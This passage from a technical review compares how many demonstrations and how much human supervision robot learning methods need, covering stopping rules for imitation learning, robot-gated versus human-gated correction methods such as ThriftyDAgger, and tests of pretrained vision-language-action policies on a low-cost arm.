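The number is so large for two reasons. First, to keep the total error within ε = 0.1, the learner must know every feature's average to within (1 − γ)ε/(2√k), which is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so this precision requires many runs. Second, the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each run's value lies between 0 and 1. If the expert does almost the same thing every time, a few runs give a precise average, but the formula doesn't account for that.

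Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game in which an opponent picks the reward that makes the learner perform worst compared with the expert. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's formula, theirs does not multiply by k, the number of features, but it divides the tolerance by at least three, which multiplies the number of runs by nine. Their requirement is therefore 9/4 times Abbeel and Ng's with four features, but would be lower with more than nine.

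Both guarantees cover rewards that the demonstrations have made very unlikely. Brown and Niekum derive a simple version of such a worst-case bound, which puts all of the reward's weight on the feature whose rate differs most between the robot and the expert. Suppose the expert crosses more sand than the robot because sand lies on the way to the goal. The bound then allows for an expert who cares only about sand, even if every recorded move suggests that the expert wants to reach the goal. This is because the bound depends on the features of the states visited but does not depend on what the expert chose there or what the alternatives were. The Bayesian method uses the expert's choices and the alternatives, and can largely rule out an expert who cares only about sand after a few moves.

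However, the comparison with the new rule is less fair than it looks, because Trinh and colleagues set ε to 0.1 in both the older formulas and their own rule, which measure it differently. The older formulas measure ε in raw points. With γ = 0.95, a run can score up to 20 points, so 0.1 is half a percent of the maximum. In the new rule, 0.1 means a tenth of the gap between the best policy and a random one. If that gap were 5 points, the matching raw tolerance would be 0.5, and the first guarantee would require 64,963 demonstrations. The older guarantees also count whole trajectories, while the new rule counts single actions in the gridworld. The difference would still be very large after correcting for both.

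Abbeel and Ng also tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features. Their formula would require about a billion trajectories for a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, but the learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few. In a driving simulator, the learner picked up each of five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible.

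The newer guarantee from Bajgar and colleagues is no closer to the number of answers needed in practice. It is the first for a robot that chooses its own questions and learns from an expert who makes mistakes. They prove that, as long as the robot lacks the required confidence, there is some state where an answer is expected to remove at least a fixed amount of uncertainty. Since the robot starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it must eventually finish. But the fixed amount is tiny. For a grid of 100 squares with four actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and both tolerances at 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion answers, while their robot needed about 50 on a grid of that size.

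The older guarantees have the advantage that they hold whatever weights the expert has in mind and don't depend on a model of how people make mistakes. The regret rule needs far fewer demonstrations because it assumes such a model, so its 95% figure is only as reliable as that assumption.

### Eleven people teach the robot

Trinh and colleagues then asked 11 people to teach the gridworld and driving tasks through an online interface. Each person taught both tasks under all three stopping rules without knowing which rule was in use. In the gridworld, they had to guide the robot to the goal while avoiding low-reward squares. In the driving task, they made up their own reward, for instance by giving points for keeping right and taking them away for collisions. When the robot reported that it had enough demonstrations, they looked at its policy and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched what they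 intended.

| | Regret rule | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of states needed, gridworld | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Share of states needed, driving | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Mean rating, gridworld | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Mean rating, driving | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The differences in the share of states were statistically significant in both tasks. The differences in ratings came fairly close to significance but didn't reach it. With 11 people and a subjective 1-to-5 scale, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so it doesn't show that the policies were equally good. But it suggests that people were no less happy with the robot that asked for the least.

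The volunteers made mistakes in 8% of demonstrations in the driving task, even though they were following rules they had written themselves, compared with 14% in the gridworld. Both rates are within the range in which false stops stayed below 5% in simulation. The published results for the volunteers include only shares of states and ratings, not the robot's true regret, so they don't show whether false stops were equally rare with people.

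With the regret rule, the learner needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated teacher at the same threshold. Trinh and colleagues think this is because people chose informative examples, while the simulated teacher picked states at random. A person who wants a robot to avoid mud will probably show it a turn next to the mud. A randomly chosen state is more often plain floor, where the right move is compatible with almost any reward.

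A small experiment supports this explanation. The simulated teacher gave only informative demonstrations in some trials. In others, it gave only ambiguous ones, which were either repeats or moves that would make sense in many different environments. The robot asked for more demonstrations when they were ambiguous.

The convergence rule needed the fewest states in the discrete simulations, but with people it needed two to three times as many as the regret rule. Better teaching might also explain this reversal. Informative demonstrations keep changing the robot's policy, as mistakes do, so it takes longer to get three in a row that leave it unchanged. In simulation, letting the robot choose the state gave a saving of 13% over random choices. That saving may not carry over to people, because they already choose better than random.

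### Sufficiency for pouring and scooping

A single move on a grid can reveal a lot about what the teacher wants, but when someone pours from a cup, the requirement applies to the whole movement, because the cup has to stay upright until it is above the bowl. Das, Patankar and colleagues (2024), in *Screw Geometry Meets Bandits*, argue that the method of Trinh and colleagues doesn't suit such tasks, and propose a test that needs no reward.

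The teacher holds the robot's arm and guides it through the task. Software then divides the path of the robot's hand into *screw motions*, which combine a turn around an axis with a slide along it, like a screw going into wood. A sequence of these can approximate any movement of a rigid object as closely as desired. When the bowl is somewhere else, the software shifts the relevant parts of the sequence to match and fills in the path between them. The new path keeps the constraints of the original, so a cup that stayed upright in the demonstration also stays upright in the new path.

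The new path can still fail if it would bend a joint further than the arm allows. A computer can check this without moving the robot. Das and colleagues therefore call a set of demonstrations sufficient if, for at least a chosen share of the possible object positions, at least one demonstration leads to a path the arm can follow.

1. It divides the work area into K regions and draws (2/ε²) · log(2K/δ) random object positions in each.
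2. It tries to plan a path for every position and finds the region with the highest failure rate.
3. If that rate is low enough, it stops. Otherwise it asks for a demonstration in that region, at the failed position where a joint reached its limit earliest in the movement.

In the main experiment, the robot had to be 95% confident of finding a path for at least 95% of the positions in each of 16 regions. With ε = 0.02, that meant simulating about 32,000 positions per region, or half a million in total, after every demonstration. The simulations use a lot of computing but require no effort from the teacher. The robot needed two demonstrations for pouring and four for scooping. In repeated simulated runs with different numbers of regions, it never needed more than seven.

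When the researchers treated the whole table as one region, the robot reached a 95% success rate with two demonstrations and stopped asking for more. They tested the same two demonstrations region by region and found a corner where the success rate was only 60%. A corner that makes up a sixteenth of the table lowers the overall rate by just 2.5 percentage points, so it is easy to miss in an average.

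Das and colleagues ran 64 of the planned movements on a real two-armed Baxter robot, and no joint exceeded its limits. They had selected positions for which planning had already succeeded, so this shows that the simulation modeled the joints correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the robot can pour. The method also assumes that every demonstration is correct and every object's position is known, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of objects. If one object needs 16 regions, three could need about 4,000.

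### When "enough" is wrong

A teacher notices when a robot wastes their time by asking for too many demonstrations. But they may not notice that it has stopped asking too early until something goes wrong, because the robot's announcement that it has seen enough is their signal to stop checking.

The stopping rule allows some false stops by design. With α = 0.95, the robot may stop when it estimates a 5% chance that its regret is above the limit. The rule also ignores how far above the limit the regret might be. In the numerical example, the worst of the 100 regrets was 0.61, but the robot's decision would have been the same if it had been 6.1. For the hospital robot, a regret that large could mean dropping the patient. Brown and Niekum advise choosing α according to how catastrophic a failure could be. This helps, but a higher α requires more samples and demonstrations.

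Averaging causes a similar problem. A normalised regret of 0.1 could mean that the robot is slightly worse than optimal from every starting state, or that it is perfect from nine out of ten and no better than random from the tenth. Checking each starting state separately, as Brown and colleagues do, would distinguish these cases.

Errors in the robot's assumptions are harder to catch. Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the teacher use the same features. Suppose the teacher steers around wet paint, but the robot's features include only mud. No set of weights can represent the teacher's preference, so the robot has to treat the detours as mistakes or attribute them to something else. More demonstrations may make it more confident in a reward that leaves out the paint, and a higher α wouldn't fix that. A teacher could catch the error by watching the robot work near the paint, if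 they thought to try it.

The experiments also took place in small worlds. The robot knew or could work out where each action leads, and it could quickly find the best policy for any reward. The method must do this at every step of the random walk, which tests a new reward each time, and the whole process repeats after every demonstration. Trinh and colleagues list this repeated computation as a limitation. On a robot that learns from camera images, finding a good policy for just one reward can take a long training run. Bajgar and colleagues likewise work only with finite lists of states and assume that the robot knows β and the effects of its actions.

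All these rules respond to uncertainty by requesting more demonstrations, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a large dataset can contain demonstrations that make a policy worse, even when every one of them completed the task. Its method, Cupid, trains a policy, runs it, and estimates how each demonstration influenced the policy's success. An engineer can then remove the harmful demonstrations or choose the most useful ones to add. These estimates are based on actual performance, but someone has to run the robot and judge the results, which the regret rule was meant to avoid.

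Demonstrations that were enough in one environment may also be inadequate in another. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) consider a robot that learns in one environment and works in a second, where the same actions can have different effects. It has the expert's actions from the first environment, but only the states the expert passed through in the second. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, lets the robot stop mid-run when it can't rely on what it has learned. They prove that the robot rarely stops in the first environment and that its regret before stopping in the second is low. The robot no longer has to be right about having seen enough demonstrations, as long as stopping is safe and someone can take over.

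## Experiments in which a person corrects the robot as it works

If a robot stops because it can't rely on what it has learned, a person has to take over, and a recording of what they do can train the next policy. Many robots now learn from such corrections. The robot attempts the task, a person takes control for a few seconds when something goes wrong, and the next round of training includes the correction.

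In *human-gated* training, the person watches the robot and decides when to take control and when to give it back. HG-DAgger is the standard human-gated method. In *robot-gated* training, the robot checks its own situation as it works and asks for help when a check gives a warning, so the person can do other work between requests.

A count of corrections leaves out different demands on the person in each case. If a human-gated robot works for ten minutes and needs five seconds of help, someone still has to watch it for the full ten minutes. With a robot-gated one, the person has to stop what they were doing, work out what has gone wrong, and then find their place again. The person also relies on the robot to detect its own mistakes, because nobody may be watching.

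### A formula for the burden

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define the burden of one episode, meaning one run of the task, as

burden = C × (L + I).

C is the average number of interventions in an episode, and I is the average number of actions the person takes in each. L is the delay per intervention, which is the time to take control plus the time to give it back. Time is measured in steps, and one action takes one step.

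Suppose L is 5. Two interventions of ten actions each count as 2 × (10 + 5) = 30 steps, while four interventions of five actions each count as 4 × (5 + 5) = 40 steps, although the person takes 20 actions in both cases.

The formula doesn't count the effort of watching the robot, so it underestimates how much work a human-gated method requires. Hoque and colleagues also don't set a value for L, and the choice of value can change which method looks best.

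### When the robot asks for help

ThriftyDAgger is a robot-gated method, and its main alternatives are two earlier ones, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger. SafeDAgger trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's next action would differ from the person's by more than a set amount, and hands control to the person if so. It tends to switch control back and forth often. LazyDAgger hands over control in the same way, but the person keeps it until the difference between their actions and the robot's proposed actions falls below a lower limit, so its interventions are fewer and longer.

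Hoque and colleagues argue that a difference in actions is a poor measure of danger, because a large difference may be harmless while the arm moves through empty space, and a small one can ruin a grasp. Their method, ThriftyDAgger, uses two other tests.

The *novelty* test detects unfamiliar states. Five neural networks learn the task, each from a different random sample of the person's data. The actions they propose tend to be similar in states like those in the data and to differ elsewhere. Novelty is the variance of the proposed actions across the five networks, averaged over the components of the action.

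The *risk* test looks for states where the robot is likely to fail, whether or not they are familiar. Another network estimates Q(s, a), the discounted probability that the robot will reach the goal if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy. The risk is

risk = 1 − Q(s, a).

A robot that has to put a ring over a cylinder may wedge the ring against the cylinder's side. If the data contains many similar states, the five networks could agree on what to do even though the robot is stuck.

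The robot asks for help if either novelty or risk is above its threshold. The user sets the thresholds indirectly, by choosing how often they are willing to help. If they choose 1%, each threshold is set so that only 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. In the main experiment, novelty triggered a switch in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

The robot regains control when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median for the states it has visited. This is much stricter than the threshold for asking for help, so the person often has to steer for a long time. In the experiment below, an intervention lasted about 50 actions with ThriftyDAgger, 9 with LazyDAgger and 5 with SafeDAgger.

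### The peg-insertion results at different switching costs

A simulated arm performed the ring-and-cylinder task. A person gave 30 demonstrations of the whole task, containing 2,687 labelled states, then used a keyboard to correct the robot during 10,000 steps of training with each method. Each trained policy then made 100 attempts without help. The interventions and human actions below are averages per successful training episode. The burden at L = 60 is the human actions plus 60 times the interventions, and at L = 0 it is the human actions alone.

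| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Burden at L = 60 | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 253.2 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 100.8 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 109.7 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 96.4 | 73 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty test only | 0.99 | 7.8 | 67.2 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk test only | 0.79 | 35.1 | 82.5 | 49 |

If switching adds no steps, ThriftyDAgger requires more than three times as many steps from the person as LazyDAgger, 43.6 against 13.2. If each intervention adds 60 steps, ThriftyDAgger requires slightly fewer, 96.4 against 100.8. The two are equal when each intervention adds about 52 steps, though this figure is rough because the number of interventions varied a lot between episodes. ThriftyDAgger produced a much better policy, with 73 successes to LazyDAgger's 48.

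Neither half of ThriftyDAgger alone did nearly as well as the full method. With only the novelty test, ThriftyDAgger had a lower burden than LazyDAgger at both values of L and about the same success rate, so the full method's 24 extra successes required more human labour.

Averages over successful episodes leave out the human work in failed ones. Hoque and colleagues used these averages because a failed episode runs until its time limit, which would inflate the number of actions for the weaker methods. But the person still has to do the work in failed episodes, which accounted for about half of the human actions with LazyDAgger. The totals for all of training, excluding the initial demonstrations, look quite different from the averages.

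| Whole of training | LazyDAgger | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 82 | 124 | 84 |
| Human actions | 996 | 1,705 | 4,153 |
| Burden at L = 60 | 5,916 | 9,145 | 9,193 |
| Episodes completed | 37 of 67 | 83 of 83 | 76 of 86 |
| Burden per completed episode at L = 60 | 160 | 110 | 121 |

ThriftyDAgger had more interventions and more human actions than LazyDAgger, so its total burden is higher whatever L is. But with ThriftyDAgger, the robot and the person together also completed twice as many episodes. If those episodes were useful work, it makes sense to divide the total burden by the number of episodes, and ThriftyDAgger then has the lower burden per episode once L is above about 25 steps. If only the final policy matters, the comparison is between ThriftyDAgger's 9,193 steps of labour for 73 successes and LazyDAgger's 5,916 for 48. The experiment doesn't show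 what LazyDAgger would have achieved with another 3,000 steps of help.

The comparison with HG-DAgger is clearer. At L = 60 the two burdens are almost equal, and ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded 73 times, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger's. At L = 0, HG-DAgger needs less than half as much labour, but only because the formula doesn't count the 8,295 steps that the person watched the robot take by itself. If watching a step counts as 30% of the labour of steering one, HG-DAgger loses its advantage even with no switching delay.

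Hoque and colleagues also tested the policies after training with a person available to help. ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts, SafeDAgger in 17 and LazyDAgger in 11, so LazyDAgger needed little human labour partly because it did not request help when it should have. On a physical surgical robot threading a cable around four pegs, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts and the HG-DAgger policy in 10, a difference too small to show which is better. Behaviour cloning never succeeded in that test. Training took 27 interventions and 347 human actions for ThriftyDAgger, compared with 31 and 301 for HG-DAgger.

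### Ten people look after three robots

Robot-gated training should help most when one person looks after several robots. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people, some with no experience of robotics, to supervise three simulated robots doing the peg-insertion task. Each person tried all four methods in random order, spending 350 steps on each method.

With the robot-gated methods, people played a card game in which they had to remember the positions of matching pairs. When a robot needed help, a chime sounded and they switched screens to steer it. If several robots needed help, the robots waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, people had no card game and watched all three robots, deciding for themselves when to step in.

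| Average per person | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Pairs of cards found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Seconds spent steering | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Seconds in the whole session | 793 | 613 | 610 | 626 |

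ThriftyDAgger had the fewest interventions and the fewest human actions, so its burden here is the lowest at any value of L. People took about 20 actions per completed task with ThriftyDAgger and 43 with LazyDAgger.

The last two rows account for the time people spent watching. With HG-DAgger, people steered for 533 seconds but had to pay attention for all 793. ThriftyDAgger cut steering time by 31% and the time people had to pay attention by 54%. Part of the difference arose because the computer took longer to draw all three robots at once, but people had to keep watching during that time too.

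After the sessions, participants rated their mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5, using questions from the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a standard workload questionnaire. Both ratings were similar for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger, and significantly higher for HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. Participants found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots at once. With SafeDAgger, they complained that they couldn't make progress in the card game and that the robot kept asking for help in very similar states.

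The study also gives some idea of how large L is. People took about two seconds per action, so the 52 steps at which ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger put the same burden on people per successful episode would be a delay of about 1 minute 45 seconds. The real delay was probably much shorter. SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often as LazyDAgger, but with both they took about 1.9 seconds per action and found about 6.4 pairs of cards per minute when they weren't steering. If each switch had taken much time, SafeDAgger should have done worse on at least one of these measures. However, both figures are ratios of group averages, and someone who helped several robots in a row switched screens only once. The extra interruptions affected the frustration ratings but hardly affected the timings, so measuring L only as a time delay could make interruptions seem almost harmless even when people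 find them frustrating.

### Return on human effort

With a large fleet, someone has to decide which robots get help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, propose to judge such decisions by the *return on human effort*,

return = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time),

averaged over possible runs. M is the number of people and N the number of robots. Human time covers every step in which a person is steering a robot or resetting one that has got stuck, and the 1 only prevents division by zero.

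Suppose 10 people look after 100 robots, which complete 800 tasks and earn a point for each. The people help for 4,000 steps, which is 40 units because the experiments count help in hundreds of steps. The return is 0.1 × 800 / 41, or about 1.95. If the robots completed as many tasks with half as much help, the return would be 3.8.

Unlike the burden formula, the return combines labour and results in one number, but it leaves out the time people spend switching between robots and waiting. A person who helps ten robots for five steps each scores the same as one who helps a single robot for 50. Because of the factor M/N, idle people even raise the return, and adding ten who never help anyone would double it in the example. Hoque and colleagues list the lack of a switching delay among their limitations, along with the assumption that people always know what every robot is doing.

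A simulation with 100 robots and 10 supervisors compared several rules for allocating help. The supervisors were programs that had already mastered the tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. The best rule, C.U.R., sends help first to robots that are stuck, then to those whose policy is uncertain, then to those at risk of getting stuck. For an initial period, however, it leaves stuck robots where they are so that supervisors can spend their time steering and the policy improves sooner. Its return was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives.

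C.U.R. did less well in a later test, in which the trained policies ran for another 10,000 steps with resets but no steering. One of the alternatives had sent help to robots at random, with a limit meant to keep its human time about the same as C.U.R.'s. The two-legged robots it trained completed 746 runs, compared with 771 for C.U.R.'s, and its robotic hands completed 7,360 tasks, compared with 6,033. C.U.R. had a clear lead only with four-legged robots, by 257 to 207. A rule can therefore have the best return during training without producing the best policy.

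The ratio can also be high because people have given very little help. One rule based only on uncertainty had a very high ratio early in the cube task, when the robots had completed few tasks and had asked for almost no help.

In a small physical test, two of the researchers supervised four robot arms that pushed blocks. C.U.R. still had the highest return, but by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest this was partly because a person may choose either of two equally good pushes. The robot then becomes uncertain which to choose and asks for help it doesn't need.

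### Charging for every step someone watches

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, count the steps an expert spends watching the robot as well as those spent correcting it. They call any step that requires the expert's attention an *expert-involved step*. Every step counts in human-gated training, but in robot-gated training only the steps in which the robot has requested help count.

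The AIM method uses an expert's behaviour to learn when the robot should ask for help. The expert watches the first two runs and steps in as needed. A network then learns to give a score of −1 to the expert's actions, and +1 to the robot's action in the same state if it differs from the expert's by more than a set tolerance. The training also passes scores back to earlier steps, so the robot can ask before it would go wrong. It asks when the score of its next action is in the top 5% of those it has seen.

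In a driving simulator, with a budget of 2,000 expert-involved steps, the AIM policy completed 82% of its test drives, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger and 58% for ThriftyDAgger. On a grid with four rooms, the AIM policy succeeded 63% of the time after about 400 expert-involved steps, while the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded 42% of the time after 2,000.

How the expert's watching time is counted affects AIM's advantage over HG-DAgger but not its advantage over ThriftyDAgger, because AIM and ThriftyDAgger are both robot-gated. In the driving test, HG-DAgger used up its budget after 2,000 steps of driving, and the expert steered in only about 900 of them. The AIM robot drove for 7,700 steps and the expert steered in 1,900, so AIM needed about twice as many labelled states from the expert. Cai and colleagues count a step of watching the same as a step of steering, which may overstate the effort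 of watching on a quiet road or understate it in heavy traffic.

The expert in all these tests was a trained program, which didn't get tired of watching or need time to react. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the method with people. The results show that AIM requests help at useful moments, but the saving in human attention is still an estimate.

### Counting the share of actions that come from a person

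Two studies from 2026 used human teachers and measured their work as a share of the robot's activity. In *E2HiL*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied robots that learn by trial and error while a person steps in to help. Over ten tasks on physical robots, they report success rates 24.9% higher and human interventions 9.3% lower than with existing methods.

These figures appear to be percentage points. On the six tasks for which the study gives full results, the share of steps under human control fell from 59.4% to 50.0%, or by about a sixth, and the success rate rose from 66.7% to 84.2%.

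As with shares of states, the total matters too, because the person would do just as much work if training took a fifth longer. Deng and colleagues report that their method learns faster, so the person's total work may have fallen by more than the share did. They didn't measure how long people spent watching or ask them about their workload.

The method changes which data the robot learns from, while the person still decides when to step in. It estimates how much each recorded step would change the randomness of the policy. It then updates the policy without the steps at either extreme, which would make the policy settle too early or hardly affect it. Most of the steps it left out came from human interventions. Much of what people contributed was therefore of little use to training or even harmful, and counting human actions would not reveal this.

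The saving is much larger in *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), where a program does most of the teaching. A person demonstrates the task once and marks the parts that need precision. The program then compares the objects in a new scene with those in the demonstration, shifts the recorded movements to match, and performs the task to produce the remaining demonstrations. In later rounds, it also takes turns with the learner, and the person steps in only when the robot is about to fail.

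One study compared a method with three standard ones, including HG-DAgger, on two tasks in simulation and two on a real arm, such as hanging a cup on a holder. The human's share of the actions was between a ninth and a tenth of what it was with the standard methods, and average success rates differed by less than 4 percentage points.

Ten people took part, and five of them also taught the real robot. They filled in the Raw TLX, which averages ratings from 0 to 100 of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

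| Raw TLX score (lower is better) | Best standard method | Easy-IIL |
|---|---|---|
| Ball through a hoop (simulated) | 56.5 | 25.3 |
| Chicken into a saucepan (simulated) | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Cup on a holder | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| Toy duck into a cooker | 81.7 | 38.3 |

People made about a tenth as many actions, but their workload scores fell by only a little over half. The scores come from a questionnaire and don't directly measure the amount of work, so they shouldn't be expected to fall in proportion to the number of actions. But monitoring probably explains part of the gap, because people still had to watch the robot throughout and be ready to prevent a failure. Zhang and colleagues say that they set out to reduce the work of operating the robot, and that other methods address the monitoring.

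With 30 demonstrations, the learner succeeded 90.0% of the time on the ball task, slightly less than the 91.7% achieved by the program that taught it. With 50 demonstrations, it outperformed the program. Anyone who needs only moderate reliability could use the program directly and skip the training and the supervision it requires.

### Counting seconds of control

In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) measured how many seconds an operator spent in control of a real two-armed robot. The system stores images and actions from the runs used to train the policy. As the robot works, the system looks for stored moments that resemble the current camera views and checks whether the policy's proposed actions resemble the actions taken then. If the match is poor twice in a row, the system hands control to the operator, and it returns control to the robot when the proposed actions match the stored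 data again.

Over two rounds of corrections on seven tasks, operators spent an average of 123 seconds per task in control with automatic switching, and 180 seconds with manual switching and the same training procedure. Average success was 80.0% with automatic switching and 68.6% with manual. But when the task was packing a towel into a box, automatic switching took more of the operator's time, 112 seconds against 83, though it also gave a better policy. In towel folding, manual switching had the higher success rate, 100% against 96%.

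Tang and Zhi think people keep control longer than necessary, which takes extra time and adds data on things the robot can already do. Each round's data included corrections from only five successful runs per task, so the recorded times may leave out work on failed runs. The study also doesn't report how long operators spent watching.

Unnecessary requests for help also burden the operator, and in a separate test two systems differed a lot in how often they made them. Tang and Zhi had the robot open a box ten times with nothing wrong. AutoIntervene never called the operator, while a monitor adapted from LazyDAgger called in eight of the ten runs. In another ten runs, they moved the box so that the robot's grasp failed. AutoIntervene called for help every time, and the LazyDAgger monitor caught four of the failures. These are small numbers from one task, but an operator who gets a false alarm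 in most runs would probably save little effort compared with watching the robot the whole time.

*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) kept the human-gated approach and measured how the need for help declined as the robot learned. It used eight tasks, from hanging up a mug to preparing breakfast with a two-armed robot on wheels. The operator moved a pair of small arms that mirrored the robot's, and took control by touching a grip. In each of four rounds, the robot made 25 attempts at a task, and a new policy then learned from all the corrections so far.

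Between the first round and the fourth, the number of takeovers per run fell by 63%, the share of time under human control by 70%, and the seconds of human control per run by 72%. By the end, the policies succeeded in 93.9% of runs without help. Policies that instead learned from 100 additional full demonstrations succeeded in 58.3%.

A person made the corrections in the six tasks on real robots. In the two simulated tasks, a person chose when to step in, but a program carried out the movement, so those tasks provide little evidence of how much effort steering takes.

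Three operators with different levels of experience also taught the mug task separately over three rounds. The cumulative share of time under human control fell from 34.6% to 19.9% for one operator, and from 16.1% to 11.8% and 16.4% to 14.7% for the other two. The relative reduction ranged from about 10% to 42% on the same task with the same equipment. Ai and colleagues note that operators supervised throughout, and they leave measuring total operator time to future work.

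### Which savings survive a change of measure

In Tang and Zhi's study, automatic switching took 32% less time than manual switching, but only 5% less when the initial demonstrations are included. Both methods started from about 977 seconds of demonstrations per task, which brings the totals to 1,100 seconds for automatic switching and 1,157 for manual. The difference in success rates remains, and is probably the better reason to prefer automatic switching.

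The evidence that corrections work better than more full demonstrations is stronger. Tang and Zhi's third group of policies learned from ten additional demonstrations per task, for a total of 1,443 seconds. AutoIntervene took 24% less time in total, or 74% less excluding the shared initial demonstrations, and its policies succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 56% for the third group.

The I3L results suggest the same even if we count the time the operator spends watching. On the four tasks with the wheeled robot, a run lasted about 83 seconds, so supervising 100 runs would take about 2 hours 20 minutes per task, however rarely the operator stepped in. Giving 100 full demonstrations would take roughly as long. Corrections may therefore have saved the operator little time, but they led to 96% success on these tasks, compared with 66% for full demonstrations. So the advantage holds whether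 we count trajectories, seconds of control or, approximately, hours of attention. In both studies, people taught real robots.

Whether the robot should ask for help or the person should watch for trouble depends on the circumstances. When people supervised three robots while doing another task, ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot asks, did better than HG-DAgger, in which the person watches, on interventions, actions, steering time, attention and reported workload. However, only ten people took part, and the robots were simulated. When someone trains a single robot and has nothing else to do, having the robot ask frees time they can't use, and HG-DAgger may need fewer actions from them. Watching is also safer if the robot's tests miss failures.

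Savings are least reliable when they are measured only in human actions or seconds of control and the person still has to watch the robot. I3L's 72% reduction in control time and Easy-IIL's nine- to tenfold reduction in actions are both of this kind. Both reduce physical work, and the questionnaires show that people using Easy-IIL noticed the difference. But neither would let one operator handle ten times as many robots, because someone would still have to watch each robot for the whole run.

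## Tests on physical robots: demonstrations, hours and money

Cowling tested how many demonstrations a robot arm needs to learn a single task, putting a green ball in a basket while leaving two red balls alone. The arm was built from a few hundred dollars of parts. Cowling arranged 200 demonstrations, each a recording of one complete run of the task, into sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones. Cowling trained four policies on each set, and the arm then made 1,340 attempts at the task, each limited to 30 seconds.

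Two of the policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, started without any robot data. The other two, π0.5 and SmolVLA, were *pretrained*, meaning they had already learned from large collections of other people's robot recordings. Both are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
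| 12 | 1 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| 25 | 11 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| 50 | 18 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 25 of 50 |
| 100 | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 6 of 30 |
| 200 | 35 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 12 of 30 |

(The π0.5 column is for the better of two training methods. The Diffusion Policy column is for recordings without the pause at the start.)

π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time with 25 demonstrations. ACT was still below that with 50 and well above it with 100, so at that level of success π0.5 needed less than half as many demonstrations. The saving in minutes is modest, because a run took only 17 seconds. Twenty-five runs are about 7 minutes of recording, and 100 are about 28. Training π0.5 on the new task also took 10.6 hours on a powerful processor, while ACT took 4.6 hours on a smaller one. For a task this short, it would be reasonable to record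 more runs and train the smaller network. The saving would matter more if each demonstration took several minutes.

The figure of 25 also leaves out the pretraining data, which other people spent time recording. The user pays nothing for that work if the model is free to download, but the robot still depends on it. Pretraining didn't always reduce the number of demonstrations needed either, since SmolVLA did barely better than ACT with 12 demonstrations and worse with 25.

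### Why the curves level off

Cowling warns against concluding from the table that π0.5 needs no more than 25 demonstrations, because each policy trained for the same number of steps however much data it had. π0.5 went over each recorded frame about 31 times with 12 demonstrations, but about twice with 200. Its performance may have levelled off because the extra data added nothing, or because training ended too soon to make use of it. Either explanation could also account for ACT's flat stretch between 100 and 200 demonstrations. The results for the smaller sets are more reliable, since those policies had the most training on each frame.

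Recordings of the attempts show that, with 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 got its gripper to the ball in 37 or 38 of every 40 attempts but carried the ball in only 28 to 31. Another hundred demonstrations of the whole task would therefore mostly repeat reaching movements that the robot had already learned. Recording only the grasp might be a better use of the demonstrator's time, though Cowling didn't test that.

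In 94 of SmolVLA's 200 attempts, the arm never started moving. When it did move, it succeeded in 66% of attempts with 50 demonstrations and 71% with 200, so the lower totals for the larger sets don't mean that the extra demonstrations made it clumsier.

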